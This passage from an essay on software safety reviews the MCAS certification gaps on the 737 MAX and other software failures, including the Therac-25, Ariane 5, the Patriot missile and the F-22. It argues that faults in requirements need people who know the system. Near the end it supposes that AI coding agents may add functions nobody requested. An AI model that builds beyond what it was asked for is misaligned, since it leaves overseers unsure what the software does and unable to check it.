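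The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. The details, including important assumptions, were in Boeing's internal documents. After a decision to remove MCAS from the draft pilot manual, the FAA board that assessed training needs also wasn't fully aware of the system.

Someone who had all the information might have questioned two of the calculations. One concerned whether pilots could control the aircraft with the stabiliser in the wrong position. The demonstration used an error of 0.6 units, which is how far the ordinary electric trim moves the stabiliser in three seconds at 0.2 degrees a second. MCAS, at 0.27 degrees a second, would have moved it about 0.8 units in the same time.

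The other calculation concerned a hazardous MCAS failure, whose probability could be no higher than 10⁻⁷. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 10⁻³, the probability that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight range, so the failure itself could be as likely as 10⁻⁴. JATR noted that this was not a standard industry approach. The multiplication makes sense only if the failure isn't hazardous outside that part of the range.

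Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had rated an MCAS failure as hazardous. JATR thought that MCAS differed enough from an earlier version on a tanker aircraft that Boeing should have highlighted it to the FAA as novel. Various people knew the relevant facts, but the certification process didn't bring them together. It is therefore hard to accept Prokop's classification of the crashes as an "unknown-unknown", a problem that nobody could have discovered beforehand with reasonable effort.

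An AI reviewer with all the documents might have pointed out that the plans and the design described different versions of MCAS. But an FAA reviewer, human or AI, would have needed Boeing's internal documents to make that comparison.

The history of human-written software is a problem for anyone who wants to reject agent-written software because nobody understands it. People wrote the software for the 737 MAX, and the FAA certified the plane without adequate awareness of MCAS. Hospitals used the Therac-25, whose software was the work of one programmer. At Darlington, the programmers finished the software before anyone could satisfy the regulator that it was right. A fair comparison would therefore be between the burner project and conventional projects as companies actually run them. People may understand the software in many of those projects less well than one would expect from the review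 records.

### Which faults need a person who knows the system

Leveson and Turner thought Therac-25 was unusual because coding errors contributed to the accidents. They wrote that most computer-related accidents had involved requirements that left something out or dealt wrongly with the system's environment. This matches the studies of where faults begin, and it suggests that knowledge of the machine and its use matters more than knowledge of the code.

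Some of the incidents on Prokop's list illustrate the difference:

| Fault | What could have found it | What somebody would have had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 rocket, 1996: a number was too large for its new format | A proof that every conversion fits | The range of possible inputs |
| Patriot missile system, 1991: a rounding error grew with running time | Numerical analysis, or a long enough test | How long crews leave the system running |
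| Therac-25: the program missed a quick correction | A test with fast editing, or a proof that the beam and the equipment always match | That operators type fast, or that a mismatch is deadly |
| F-22, 2007: software failed at the date line | A realistic test flight | Where the aircraft will fly |
| 737 MAX: MCAS acted on faulty sensor input | Analysis of a single sensor failure during flight | How the aircraft and its pilots would respond |

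Once someone supplies the knowledge in the last column, tools or tests could do much of the remaining work. For the first two faults, that knowledge is a number or a time limit. For the 737 MAX, it includes how pilots react when several alarms sound at once, which is much harder to specify. So finding missing hazards and wrong requirements seems to require people who know the system and its use, while finding many coding mistakes does not.

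Unintended interactions are harder to classify as caught or missed. Hager found the one in the Therac-25 by experimenting with the machine, but only after it had injured two of the hospital's patients. Someone would probably have had to know both that operators edit quickly and that the program took eight seconds to set the magnets to find it beforehand. On the burner project, the furnace experts know the first kind of fact and the agents' code contains the second. The engineer has to connect them, or give an agent enough information about the furnace to look for the connection.

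These patterns may not hold for agent-written software, because the studies describe mistakes that people made. If agents make fewer coding mistakes, a larger share of the remaining faults will be in the requirements, and reading code will catch a smaller share of them. If agents often add functions that nobody requested, people may have to read more code to find out what those functions do. Manufacturers could start to test whether the patterns hold by recording who or what found each fault and whether any test would have caught it.
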